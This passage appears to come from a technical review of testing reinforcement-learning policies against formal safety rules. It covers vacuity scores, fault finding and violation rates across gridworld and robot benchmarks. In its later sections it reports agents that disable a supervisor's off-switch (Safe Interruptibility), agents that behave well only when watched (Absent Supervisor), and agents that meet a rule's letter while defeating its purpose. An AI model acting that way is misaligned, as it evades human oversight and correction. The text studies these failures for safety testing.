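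Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) found something similar on a grid with lava in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*. In about 6,815 of their 10,000 randomly generated setups, the agent had no safe route to the goal. Their standard agent succeeded in all the others. Versions that lacked information about lava, or a penalty for entering it, failed in about 2,138 of the solvable setups. These agents plan with a model of the grid and didn't learn by reinforcement, but tests of a learned policy on random maps would also risk mistaking impossible setups for agent errors.

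Finding a bug in this sense still doesn't identify the bad decision. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) adds the idea of a fault, a decision that takes the agent from a state where it could still avoid failure to one where it might not be able to. In the run that cuts past the alarm (a1, b1, b2, c2, d2, d1, e1), all six states before the goal are bugs, because the policy breaks the alarm rule from each of them and another policy could have obeyed it. Stepping on the alarm at c2 is not a fault, because the rule allows it if a reset follows. Even at d1, with seven moves left, the agent can go back up to e3 in three moves and reach the goal in two more. The only fault is the last move, from d1 to the goal, because it ends the episode with the alarm ringing.

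Jain and colleagues look for faults by working backwards along a failed run and searching, at each state, for whether any safe policy exists. They tested small networks that they had trained by Q-learning or taken from earlier work. In tasks with random outcomes, their fuzzer favoured the outcomes closest to an unsafe state, which produced many more unsafe runs than choosing at random. They found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and nearly always just one. That percentage doesn't measure how common faulty policies are, because they deliberately picked unsafe policies.

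Their planner ignores the goal and looks only for a way to stay safe. This is reasonable for a rule that must always hold, but it can make failures look more avoidable than they are. If the only way to the goal leads through a hazard, an agent can still obey the hazard rule by walking back and forth until time runs out. To find out whether the agent could have satisfied the whole specification, a tester has to give the planner all of it, including the goal.

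Even when a planner can solve the task, training a policy can be worthwhile because a trained network picks an action almost immediately, while a planner may have to search for a long time. The planner's task can also be easier than the policy's. Jain and colleagues point out that staying safe is a simpler problem than earning the most reward, and their search settled almost all the states in a fraction of a second. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) presents a newer method that starts from the learned policy and changes it as little as possible until it is safe, which is quick when only a few decisions are bad.

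On harder tasks, the tester has to rely on partial checks that confirm some bugs and miss others. Steinmetz and colleagues try every sequence of up to two actions and then let the policy continue. If it now reaches the goal, the original failure was avoidable. This check confirmed 97.8% of the bugs in a transport puzzle but only 19.8% in VisitAll, where the agent has to visit a set of locations. They also prove that an optimistic estimate of what is achievable can't confirm a bug unless the tester also finds a better plan.

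Other policies can show that a test is solvable. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) run several policies on each test and keep only the tests that at least one policy passes. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) compare a policy with earlier versions from its own training, and can switch between versions in the middle of a run. Both methods require few resources, and a single success proves that the task is solvable. If every policy fails, however, the task may be impossible, or the policies may all have learned the same mistake.

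These methods work well together. For example, a fuzzer can find a violation, and a planner can then determine whether the policy could have avoided it.

| Method | What it needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring sampled runs | A simulator, a monitor for each rule, and independent runs | An estimate of the violation rate, or an upper bound on it, for the chosen starting states |
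| Probabilistic model checking | A discrete model with transition probabilities, and a policy without memory | The violation probability in that model, and the lowest that any policy could achieve |
| One-step network verification | The network's weights, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs | Proof that no input in the set causes a forbidden action, or an input that does |
| Whole-run network verification | The same, plus a description of how each action changes the next input | The same for several steps, if the verifier finishes in time |
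| Search-based and fuzz testing | A simulator that can reach chosen states, and a way to recognise failure | Examples of failure, but never proof that there are none |
| Metamorphic testing | Two related situations, and a known relation between the right responses | That the policy is wrong in at least one of them, if the relation fails |
| A planner, used with any of these | A model or simulator to search, and enough time | Whether the policy could have avoided a failure, and sometimes which decision caused it |

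## When a policy obeys a rule, did the rule matter?

In the previous section's example, a policy completed 300 runs without a violation, but the alarm went off in only 15 of them. In the other 285, the alarm rule required nothing of the agent. The policy may have avoided c2 because of the rule, or c2 may not have been on its route, and the number of violations would be zero either way.

Engineers who verify hardware designs have dealt with this problem since the 1990s. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) give the example of the rule "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which holds vacuously in any system where no request ever occurs. They quote researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who found that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously during a new design's first verification runs, and that these passes always pointed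 to a real problem. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity after a property passes.

The usual check replaces part of the formula and sees whether the verdict changes. If the system still passes when acknowledgments can never happen, the acknowledgments did not affect the verdict. Bacchiani adapts this check to learned policies. The audit examines whether the policy satisfied the formula, then whether a given clause mattered in the successful runs, and then why.

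### Making the reset impossible

Bacchiani's FrozenLake specification is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Both of the eight-move routes described earlier satisfy it, although only one of them touches the activation square. To separate them, replace "reset" with "false", as if no reset could ever happen. F false never holds, so the last clause now holds only if "act" never becomes true, and the specification turns into

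F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act

The route that avoids the activation square also satisfies this. The other route violates it, so that run needed its reset. This test distinguishes the two routes even though they have the same length, return and satisfaction probability.

The replacement must always make the formula harder to satisfy, which Bacchiani calls strengthening. "Reset" is therefore replaced with "false", while a fact that appears under a "not" or in the "if" part of an "if … then" is replaced with "true".

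A policy's conditional vacuity score for a clause is

V = 1 − (share of successful runs in which the clause mattered)

where the clause mattered if the run satisfies the original formula but not the strengthened one. Suppose a policy on the running grid sometimes picks its moves at random, and ten runs from a1 come out like this:

| Route | Runs | Satisfies the specification | Still does if reset is impossible |
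|---|---|---|---|
| Through c3, then down column d to the goal | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Through c3 and over the reset cell, with the alarm silent | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Over the alarm, then over the reset cell | 3 | Yes | No |
| Over the alarm and straight to the goal | 2 | No | Not counted |

Eight runs succeeded, and the reset mattered in three of them, so V = 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. The one run in the second row visited the reset cell when nothing was ringing, so counting visits to e3 would have given the wrong answer.

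The calculation excludes the two failed runs. Including them could make the rule seem to matter a great deal for a policy that constantly sets off the alarm and ignores it. A policy that never satisfies the formula has no score.

Ten runs are too few to estimate the score precisely. Three out of eight gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.91 for the true score. Bacchiani avoids this problem by computing the score exactly from a model of the environment. If the policy and environment are both deterministic, V from a single start can only be 0 or 1.

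The score suits conditional rules better than plain requirements. In F goal, replacing "goal" with "false" makes the specification impossible to satisfy, so the clause matters by construction in every successful run. The same happens with "hazard" in G ¬hazard, even on a map where the only hazard is in a far corner, away from any sensible route. Bacchiani calls such facts root-necessary and uses their scores only as sanity checks.

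### What else could the policy have done?

A score of 1 means the policy never needed the reset clause. Training could have caused this, or the environment could have left no alternative. For example, if a wall enclosed the reset cell on the running grid, every lawful run would have to avoid the alarm, and V would be 1 for any policy that succeeds.

Bacchiani therefore computes an environmental floor, the lowest score any policy can get while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. Without the wall, the floor for the grid in the running example is 0, because an agent can cross the alarm, pass the reset cell and reach the goal in eight moves. With the wall, the floor is 1. Subtracting the floor from the policy's score gives the vacuity that the environment didn't force.

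In a small deterministic environment, a program can find the floor by trying every sequence of actions. In other environments, Bacchiani guesses a score, uses linear programming to check whether some policy could achieve it, and repeats this, halving the range of possible answers each time.

The floor shows what was possible, but the policy that reaches it may be one that no learner would ever find. Bacchiani's other comparison is with policies that learners did find. For each policy, the comparison pool consists of trained policies whose satisfaction probability is within 0.02 of its own and whose task return is within 5% of the range of possible returns. Then

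excess = the policy's V − the average V of the other policies in the pool

A positive excess means that the policy relies on the clause less often than other policies that do equally well.

On larger problems, a monitor can still check sampled runs exactly, so V becomes an estimate with a confidence interval. The floor is harder to replace because it is a claim about every possible policy, including those nobody has trained.

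### The same success under three reward schemes

Bacchiani trained Q-learning agents on FrozenLake with three rewards, using 50 random seeds for each: the task reward alone, the sparse acceptance reward, and the sparse acceptance reward plus potential-based shaping. The floor for the reset clause is 0, so every agent could have found a lawful route that used the clause.

| Reward in training | Mean excess | 95% interval | Policies that avoided the trigger |
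|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

One policy trained on the task reward broke the specification, so it has no score. Bacchiani reports that 44 of the sparse policies had a positive excess. The other two counts in the last column follow from the published means. This version of FrozenLake is deterministic, so each policy either avoids the activation square or doesn't. If 96 of the 149 successful policies avoid it, a policy that does so has an excess of 1 − 95/148 = 0.358, and any other policy has 0 − 96/148 = −0.649. The sparse mean is then

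(44 × 0.358 − 6 × 0.649) / 50 = 0.237

The other two means come out right as well, with 28 and 24 avoiders.

The counts are easier to interpret than the excess. The excess compares policies with each other, so it averages to zero over the whole pool. If sparse reward produces many avoiders, the means for the other two schemes will tend to be negative whatever their policies do. Almost half of the shaped policies avoided the trigger, so shaping's mean excess of −0.165 does not show that shaping taught agents to use the reset clause. With this many seeds, the difference in avoidance between shaping (48%) and task reward (57%) could be chance, but the difference between sparse reward and the other two is too large to be chance.

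Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards a tenth and ten times as large, with other learning rates and exploration schedules, and with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates using the value of the action the agent actually takes next. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one reward scale or update rule, though it comes from a single map.

Sparse reward may lead to avoidance because the agent gets no reward until it completes a lawful run by accident, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation. A random run that touches the activation square must also find the reset square, so the first successes are mostly runs that missed both. Once the agent has a route that earns the full reward, it gains nothing by switching to another.

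By these counts, 21 of the 49 policies in the task-only row triggered the obligation and then discharged it, although their reward had nothing to do with resets. The reset square must have been on their way. They score V = 0, the best possible, but that doesn't prove that training taught them the rule. The score describes what a run needed in order to satisfy the formula, so it doesn't distinguish a policy that goes to the reset square because it owes a reset from one that would have gone there anyway.

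### When the environment or chance decides

In Bacchiani's version of Taxi, a standard grid task about picking up and dropping off a passenger, a taxi that enters a maintenance-warning situation must revisit the maintenance location before the episode ends. Under all three reward schemes, every trained policy delivered the passenger and avoided the warning situation, so each policy satisfied this requirement only because it never applied.

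Bacchiani calls this invariance and advises against crediting the learner, because the clause has the same role however the agent was trained. That advice is sound, but the explanation that the environment fixes the role goes slightly beyond the evidence. A clause counts as invariant if all the learned policies agree or if the floor shows they had no choice, and the result given for Taxi is that they agree. With five seeds per scheme, there were 15 policies in all. By the previous section's formula for clean runs, even if all 15 stayed out of the warning situation, up to 18% of such policies could still enter it. And if the learners all stayed out because the maintenance visit would take extra moves, the reward is as much a cause as the map.

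Two further cases come from OfficeWorld, where an agent fetches coffee and mail and takes them to an office. In one, a rule forbids stepping on decorations. Agents can go around the decorations at no disadvantage, so those trained under every scheme avoid them, even when the reward ignored the formula. Perfect compliance with this rule therefore doesn't show that training for it was necessary.

In the other case, the formula accepts coffee and then mail, or mail and then coffee. An agent that fetches the coffee first satisfies one side of the "or" and makes the other side vacuous. All the policies satisfied the formula with the same return, and each side was vacuous in roughly half of the cases, with no clear difference between reward schemes. Which side went unused therefore seems to have depended on chance during training. This doesn't need fixing, since an "or" is meant to allow one side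 to go unused.

Vacuous clauses aren't always defects in hardware verification either, despite IBM's experience. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that people who verify real systems regard only some of the vacuous passes they find as problems.

The Water Tank results go the other way. The task comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), in which a controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre tank. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out every second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve has to keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. For closing the valve, the rule is

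G((open ∧ X closed) → (X X closed ∧ X X X closed))

and there is a matching rule for opening it.

A controller can't avoid these triggers for long. The tank drains if the valve stays shut and overflows if it stays open, so a controller has to both open and close the valve to keep the water within bounds. With both the sparse and the shaped reward, the learned policies satisfied the specification almost every time, and V was 0 for both switching rules.

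This is better evidence than Taxi provides, because the policies met the condition and then behaved as required. But the score only records whether the clause mattered at some point in a run, so one easy switch with the tank half full counts as much as a dozen difficult ones. Opening the valve is difficult when the tank is nearly full, because the valve then has to stay open for three seconds and may let in 6 litres, so the shield in the 2017 paper blocks opening above 93 litres. A policy with V = 0 may never have faced this case.

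These comparisons only make sense where learners succeed and do about equally well. On some of Bacchiani's other tasks, certain reward schemes never produced a policy that obeyed the specification, or the task reward favoured breaking it.

### Removing the rule and retraining

Whether a clause mattered in a run and whether it influenced training are separate questions. Bacchiani proves a theorem about why the obvious test for influence on training can fail. That test is to remove the clause, train again and compare the policies.

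Dropping the reset clause from the FrozenLake specification leaves a weaker formula, F goal ∧ G ¬hole. Any run that satisfies the full specification also satisfies the weaker formula, so a policy that satisfies the specification with probability 1 also satisfies the weaker formula with probability 1. No policy can do better than that under the sparse reward, so the same policy is optimal for both formulas. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so the result also holds for the shaped reward.

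On FrozenLake, both eight-move routes are optimal whether or not the formula includes the reset clause. If an agent trained with the clause takes the route that avoids the activation square, and an agent trained without it takes the other, they may have just broken the tie between the routes differently. If both agents take the same route, the clause might still have made that route more likely.

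Bacchiani concludes that any difference between the two training runs may be due only to tie-breaking. That is right for a pair of policies but too pessimistic about large groups of them. The weaker formula also has optimal policies that the stronger one rules out, such as stepping on the activation square and going straight to the goal. If many of 50 agents trained without the clause did this, and none of 50 trained with it did, the clause would be the obvious cause, since nothing else differed. Under the theorem, however, the absence of a difference is not evidence that the clause had no influence. The theorem doesn't apply if no policy can satisfy the stronger formula with certainty, for instance on slippery ice where every route carries some risk of falling into a hole.

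There is a more basic difficulty with removing one part of a formula. In G(alarm → F reset), the replacement that makes the rule easier to satisfy is "true" for "reset". This turns the clause into G(alarm → F true), which always holds. Replacing "F reset" with "true" also makes the clause always hold, and so does replacing "alarm" with "false". All three edits delete the entire rule, so retraining on the result can't show which part of it had an effect. Bacchiani calls this a collision. The audit also rejects edits that reduce the formula to a constant, and edits that make no difference in the environment at hand. (If the water cell were walled off, for example, the running grid's lava rule would mean the same as "never enter lava".)

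To see how common these problems are, Bacchiani applied the purely syntactic checks to 173 published specifications. Of these, 149 came from DeepLTL, a method for training agents to follow many different formulas, and 24 from work on reward machines, which describe tasks as automata. The specifications contain 4,526 places where one could weaken a formula, and only 631 (about 14%) passed every check. Collisions affected 3,482 places, and 1,297 were root-necessary, with some in both groups. No place in the DeepLTL files passed every check. Nobody trained agents for this part, so the results don't show how policies behave. They do suggest that researchers who test a clause by deleting it will often be testing something else.

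Bacchiani's benchmarks had no suitable place either, so it was unclear whether the audit could detect an influence on training. As a control, Bacchiani trained agents on FrozenLake with two incompatible objectives, one requiring a visit to the activation square and the other forbidding it. An agent can satisfy either objective with certainty and earn the same task return, but no run satisfies both, so the theorem doesn't apply. All 50 agents in each group learned the objective they were given.

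The comparison applied maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two groups of samples are, to where the policies spend their time. The squared value was 0.618, and differences between seeds alone would rarely raise it above 0.026 (p = 0.0005). So the method can detect an influence, but this was an easy test because successful agents in the two groups had to behave differently. A clause that only makes one lawful route more likely than another would have a much smaller effect, and the control doesn't establish how small an effect the method can detect.

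### Is avoiding the trigger good enough?

An agent that never sets off the alarm has obeyed the alarm rule, arguably in the best way, because the rule exists so that no alarm is left ringing. Designers sometimes want an agent to avoid the situations where a rule would apply. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) considers agents whose own actions lead them into situations where two rules conflict and every choice breaks one of them. It suggests punishing even the lesser violation, so that the agent learns to avoid such situations.

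But an agent can also avoid a trigger in ways that defeat the rule's purpose. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots that share a six-cell maze, each with two corners to keep visiting. The specification requires the first robot to keep visiting its corners if the other robot keeps visiting its own. A standard tool computed a strategy for the first robot, with no learning involved. The robot waits for the other to move away, then parks on one of the other's corners forever. The other robot can no longer keep visiting both its corners, so the first satisfies its specification without having to visit its own.

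Majumdar and colleagues propose requiring that, at every point, the other robot could still complete its visits. They show that this isn't a property of single runs, because it depends on what could have happened next as well as what did. A monitor that reads one trace at a time therefore can't check it. The vacuity score also can't distinguish a robot that blocks the trigger from one that keeps out of the way, since both get a 1.

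*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) defines norm avoidance as following a norm's formal rules while circumventing its purpose, as the taxi did when it idled until evening. The test scenarios in Alcaraz's thesis vary whether the agent itself or something outside it makes the norm inapplicable, and whether a fully compliant path to the goal exists. Both are worth checking for any vacuous clause, but judging the policy also requires knowing what the rule is for. The formula does not distinguish a taxi that drives gently enough never to trigger a maintenance warning from one that wears out its brakes while keeping the warning light off, but if the warning stands for real wear, only the first taxi is doing well.

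If an agent avoids the situation that triggers a rule, even for a sensible reason, a tester can't learn from ordinary runs how it would behave after the trigger, however many they watch. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) argues that a run that never meets a rule's precondition isn't a useful test of that rule.

The gap matters most when triggers can happen by accident. In Gymnasium's standard version of *Frozen Lake*, the ice is slippery by default, so the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and slides to each side a third of the time. An agent that walks past the activation square on a neighbouring cell would slide onto it one time in three. Bacchiani's agents trained and ran on ice that was not slippery, so 44 of the 50 sparse policies could avoid the square completely.

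Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the condition that triggers a rule, but reports no such test for these policies. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes one on a grid where the agent should head for a checkpoint. If it slips north towards a playground, it should go back to the start and try again. The researchers forced the agent to move north, then checked whether the duty to return held from there.

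Bacchiani also suggests that when two policies are equally successful, developers should prefer the one that exercises the clause, or retrain towards it. This is questionable for a deployed system, because it would mean choosing an agent that regularly sets off the alarm and resets it over one that doesn't set it off, just because the first has supplied more evidence. Developers can get the same evidence by forcing the trigger in a test, without the alarms in deployment.

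The result of a forced test depends partly on the kind of learner. Bacchiani's lookup tables have separate rows for "reset owed", so the agent has to relearn there how to cross the ice safely. Random exploration sometimes takes the agent into those rows. From there, only runs that reset receive the sparse reward, while the task reward does not favour resetting at all. A policy trained with either reward can score 1.

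A neural network doesn't keep separate rows, so what it learned before the trigger might or might not carry over. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained deep Q-networks on Amidar, a game in which the player fills in line segments while avoiding enemies. When they started a trained agent with one segment already filled in, which left it slightly closer to finishing the level, its score fell by a factor of ten. In some of the altered states, the agents mostly stood still. Their best remedy was to begin each training episode with up to 50 random actions, which almost doubled the reward in the unfamiliar states. For the alarm rule, the equivalent would be to start some training episodes on c2, with the alarm already ringing.

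## Which rules do agents break or neglect most often?

No study supports a general ranking. Studies that report violations for each rule differ in their tasks, their training and what they count. Bacchiani counts training runs that end in a policy which breaks a rule, while robot studies usually report the share of time spent over a limit. These measures can give very different figures for the same behaviour. An agent that always takes the straight route on the running grid breaks the lava rule in 100% of its runs, but only one of its four moves goes into lava, so its violation rate per move is 25%.

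A count of violations also misses two problems. An agent may never meet the situation a rule covers, as happened with the maintenance rule in Taxi. Or it may obey every rule and still fail the task, for example by stepping back and forth until time runs out.

### Rules that reduce the reward

The clearest violations involve rules that make the task reward harder to earn. In Safe Interruptibility, the grid with a button that disables a supervisor's means of stopping the agent, the specification is

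F goal ∧ G ¬button

Agents pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs with the task reward, and in none of the runs with the rewards that Bacchiani built from the specification. In the three exceptions, the agents probably avoided the button only because they failed to learn the policy that earns the most, which includes pressing it. More training with the task reward would, if anything, make violations more common.

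The policies that left the button alone followed the rule in every episode but satisfied the whole specification in only half of them. No policy can do better, presumably because the supervisor stops an obedient agent in the other half before it reaches the goal.

A satisfaction probability of 0.5 also turns up in Absent Supervisor, where it means something quite different. A supervisor is present in about half of the episodes and punishes the agent for taking a shortcut. The specification covers the other half:

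F goal ∧ G(supervisor absent → ¬punishment)

Here "punishment" marks the punishable behaviour, whether or not anyone is there to punish it. Agents trained on the task reward ended at 0.5 on this measure in all 50 training runs. We would expect this result from a policy that behaves well when watched and takes the shortcut when unwatched. Such a policy would break the rule every time the rule applies.

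All 50 agents trained with the sparse acceptance reward also had a satisfaction probability of 0.5. This is harder to explain, because the reward gives them nothing for an unlawful shortcut. They may have found a route to the goal in the supervised episodes, where any route is lawful, but never found the longer route they needed in the unsupervised ones. In that case, they may have failed the unsupervised episodes by not reaching the goal at all. Adding shaping raised the satisfaction probability to 1 in all 50 runs, so a lawful policy existed and the learner could find it.

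In Whisky-and-Gold, the agent has to reach some gold without drinking the whisky on the way, and drinking makes all its later actions unreliable. The best policy for the task reward never touches the whisky, so the reward doesn't conflict with the rule. Even so, only 27 of 50 agents trained on that reward satisfied the specification with certainty, compared with all 50 under each of the other two rewards. A larger training budget fixed the problem. Agents in Safe Interruptibility also often break a simple prohibition, but more training doesn't help them. Without the exact optimum, a tester wouldn't know that the two cases differ in this way.

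Aligned rules can also look easy to follow simply because agents are playing well. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trained agents on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. Under one of their specifications, the submarine must not surface without a diver on board, use up its oxygen or get hit. An agent trained without any constraints rarely violated this specification, because it closely matches good play.

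### How strongly does reward predict violations?

In *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Malomgré and Simoens measured how often agents broke three rules on the same simulated body, the Ant, a standard four-legged robot. The robot shouldn't move faster than 6 units, tilt its body more than 45°, or swing its hips faster than 5 units. The researchers trained some agents on the task reward alone and others with an extra reward learned from demonstrations of walking. For each rule, they also calculated the correlation between an agent's reward and its violation rate across many training checkpoints.

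| Training and measure | Speed | Tilt | Hip speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: share of time over the limit | 0.1% | 43.0% | 53.4% |
| Task reward: correlation with reward | +0.33 | −0.27 | +0.31 |
| With learned reward: share of time over the limit | 2.7% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| With learned reward: correlation with reward | +0.70 | +0.14 | +0.25 |

Speeding is the violation most strongly linked with reward, and by far the rarest. The Ant earns more reward by moving faster, but it seldom moves fast enough to break the limit. A lower limit would produce more violations without any change in behaviour, so these percentages depend partly on the limits the researchers chose.

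Tilt shows the reverse pattern. Under the task reward, the Ant spent 43% of its time tilted too far, even though checkpoints with higher reward tended to tilt less, so tilting had no obvious benefit. Its training included no information about the limit, and ordinary walking exceeds it.

Malomgré and Simoens conclude that speeding is difficult to suppress without hurting performance. The correlation is only weak evidence for this. Early in training the Ant neither walks fast nor earns much return, and later it does both, so speed and return would rise together even if a skilled agent could slow down slightly and lose almost no return. Measuring how much the speed rule reduces performance would require training agents with and without it and comparing their best returns.

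### Ordered tasks with hazards

The hardest specifications in Bacchiani's experiments combine an ordered task with several hazards. They use two grids from the 2017 shielding paper that also supplied the Water Tank. In SGW9, a 9 × 9 grid, the agent has to visit coloured areas in a fixed order, never hit a wall, and move off a bomb after three steps in a row on one:

F all colours visited ∧ G ¬wall ∧ G(three bomb steps → X ¬bomb)

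SGW15 is larger, at 15 × 9, and has a moving enemy instead of bombs. The agent must never collide with the enemy, and if the two come close, the agent must get well away before the run ends.

| Reward in training | SGW9: runs that produced a lawful policy | SGW15: runs that produced a lawful policy | Largest training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0 of 28 | 0 of 11 | 1,000,000 episodes |
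| Sparse acceptance | 0 of 28 | 0 of 11 | 2,000,000 episodes |
| Shaped | 28 of 28 | 11 of 11 | 3,000 episodes |

By the formula for clean runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 10% after 28 failures in a row and 24% after 11, but both limits are far below the shaped result. Shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal for the specification, so the sparse agents could in principle have found the same policies.

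The results don't show that agents are bad at ordering rules, because "no lawful policy" means that the whole formula failed. The agent may have visited the colours in the wrong order, visited only some of them, hit a wall, or stayed on a bomb for a fourth step. An agent that wandered harmlessly until time ran out would also fail.

Policies trained with the sparse reward plausibly failed because they wandered, since random moves may never visit every colour in order without breaking another rule. The task reward could have failed for another reason, such as favouring a route that breaks one of the rules. Running a separate monitor for each clause on the failed policies would show whether these explanations are right.

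Bacchiani also warns against ranking the reward schemes. Shaping was decisive on these two grids, but the task reward was enough in Whisky-and-Gold once the agents trained longer.

### Rules left out of training

The simplest expectation is that an agent will ignore a limit it wasn't trained to respect. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulation by removing limits and retraining a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot's task is to bring its gripper to a target position and angle under lunar gravity.

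When the robot exceeds a limit, the training method lowers its expected reward by treating the episode as if it had some probability of ending there. This probability rises to at most 25% for "soft" limits, such as those on joint torque and speed, and is 100% for "hard" limits, such as those against falling over or hitting the ground with anything but a foot.

The researchers trained one policy with all the limits, one with only the hard limits, and two with a single soft limit removed. They then ran each policy on 5,000 simulated robots for ten seconds on easy terrain. The figures are percentages of time over each limit:

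| Soft limit | All limits | Hard limits only | Without the body-speed limit | Without the joint-position limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006 | 13.92 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Hip torque | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Joint speed | 0.0 | 4.89 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Body speed | 11.58 | 22.66 | 21.79 | 12.78 |
| Joint position | 6.45 | 38.60 | 7.94 | 52.91 |
| Stumbling | 0.0 | 3.42 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
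| Foot slipping | 2.52 | 4.27 | 2.53 | 2.75 |

Without the soft limits, the robot's leg joints were too far from their normal positions 38.60% of the time, compared with 6.45% for the fully trained policy. Its knees exceeded their torque limit 13.92% of the time, compared with 0.006%. The robot could still do its task while breaking these limits, so the reward did not discourage breaking them. This is good evidence that training on the limits changed its behaviour.

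The hip torque row is an exception. The robot almost never exceeded that limit, and removing it made no difference. If the researchers had reported only the policy with all the limits, the knee and hip results would have looked equally good.

The fully trained robot broke the body-speed limit most often, 11.58% of the time, because the limit conflicts with the task. The robot may move at up to 0.25 metres per second and has ten seconds, so it can cover at most 2.5 metres, which is exactly the distance to the farthest targets. To reach them without breaking the limit, it would have to move at the maximum allowed speed the whole time. A soft limit acts much like a penalty too small to guarantee compliance, and the robot sometimes exceeds it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues regard this as intended behaviour, but it would be a serious failure if the specification said the robot must never exceed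 the limit.

They also describe the limits as fairly independent, since removing one mostly affects violations of that limit. That looks right for torque and slipping. But the robot broke the joint-position limit more often when only that limit was missing (52.91%) than when all the soft limits were (38.60%). Perhaps the other limits lead the robot to use unusual leg positions to save torque or avoid slipping. Each condition had only one policy, so the difference could also be an accident of training.

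On steep hills, the fully trained robot broke the body-speed limit 15.14% of the time and the joint-position limit 8.16%, so the limits still had an effect on harder ground. The measure doesn't show how far the robot went over a limit, so a knee slightly over its torque limit counts the same as one under a dangerous load for the same length of time.

How often agents break an omitted rule also depends on what the rest of training favours. In another experiment, Malomgré and Simoens had eight simulated walkers share narrow corridors. Before anyone enforced the rules, the walkers strayed from the demonstrated route only 3.4% of the time, because the learned reward already kept them near it. They kept to the right-hand side 55% of the time, little better than chance, because the demonstrations favoured neither side. The walkers hadn't learned either behaviour as a rule, but only the failure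 to keep right would have been noticeable.

### Obeying by doing less

Enforcement raised the walkers' compliance with the right-hand rule to 96%, but at the strength needed for this, none of the eight training runs reached a 50% success rate. The result would look excellent if only the violation rate were reported.

A more extreme example is a version of the Ant task with sparse rewards, where the robot earns 10 each time it passes a checkpoint. With the reward learned from demonstrations, it broke at least one limit 88.4% of the time and had an average return of 2.89. Malomgré and Simoens then cancelled the learned reward whenever the robot broke a limit or left the range of states in the demonstrations. Violations fell to 1.9%, but the robot barely moved, and its average return fell to 0.20, or about one checkpoint in fifty episodes.

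The 1.9% is also uncertain. The same results give this robot a violation rate of 12.9% for hip speed alone, and the rate for breaking any limit can't be lower than the rate for breaking one of them. Most of these runs also stopped about halfway through the planned training. The low return supports the main point regardless of the exact violation rate.

On the ordinary Ant task, the researchers compared agents at similar levels of return, which is a fairer test:

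| Method | Any limit broken, return of 500 to 1,000 | Any limit broken, return of 2,500 to 3,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, no enforcement | 68.7% | 80.9% |
| Learned reward cancelled after a violation | 19.4% | 63.8% |

Enforcement looks very effective among agents that walk badly. It still helps among agents that walk well, but the gap shrinks from about 49 percentage points to 17. Averaging over all of training would mix the two groups and make the rules seem easier to follow than they are for a competent agent.

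Obeying a rule can improve performance. In the corridors, moderately enforcing a rule to keep away from other walkers raised the success rate from 82% to 90%, probably because the walkers collided less.

### Budgets, distances and sequences

Rules also differ in what an agent must track. Staying two cells away from a hazard requires knowing only where the agent and the hazard are now. The lava rule requires remembering one past event, and a rule such as "enter lava at most five times" requires counting entries.

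HazardWorld, a 2020 benchmark that appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, has one category for each of these. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues collected hundreds of rules in everyday English for a 13 × 13 grid with lava, water and grass. Budgetary rules limit how often the agent may enter a kind of cell, relational rules set a minimum distance, and sequential rules forbid something after an earlier event, as in "don't walk on water after walking on grass". The agent sees only the 7 × 7 area around it.

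The agent first translates the text into a map of forbidden cells and a number of permitted violations. A separate network then chooses the actions. For sequential rules, the translator also stores where the agent has been. In tests with new rewards and newly worded rules, this agent committed fewer violations than one that processed the text and the map together.

Comparing violations across the three categories is much less informative, because a low figure for sequential rules may only mean that the agent rarely triggered them.

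The measure can also hide violations. Yang and colleagues average the number of violations over runs and then subtract the number permitted. Suppose the agent may enter lava five times per run. If it enters ten times in half its runs and never in the others, the average is five and the reported excess is zero, even though the agent broke the rule in half its runs.

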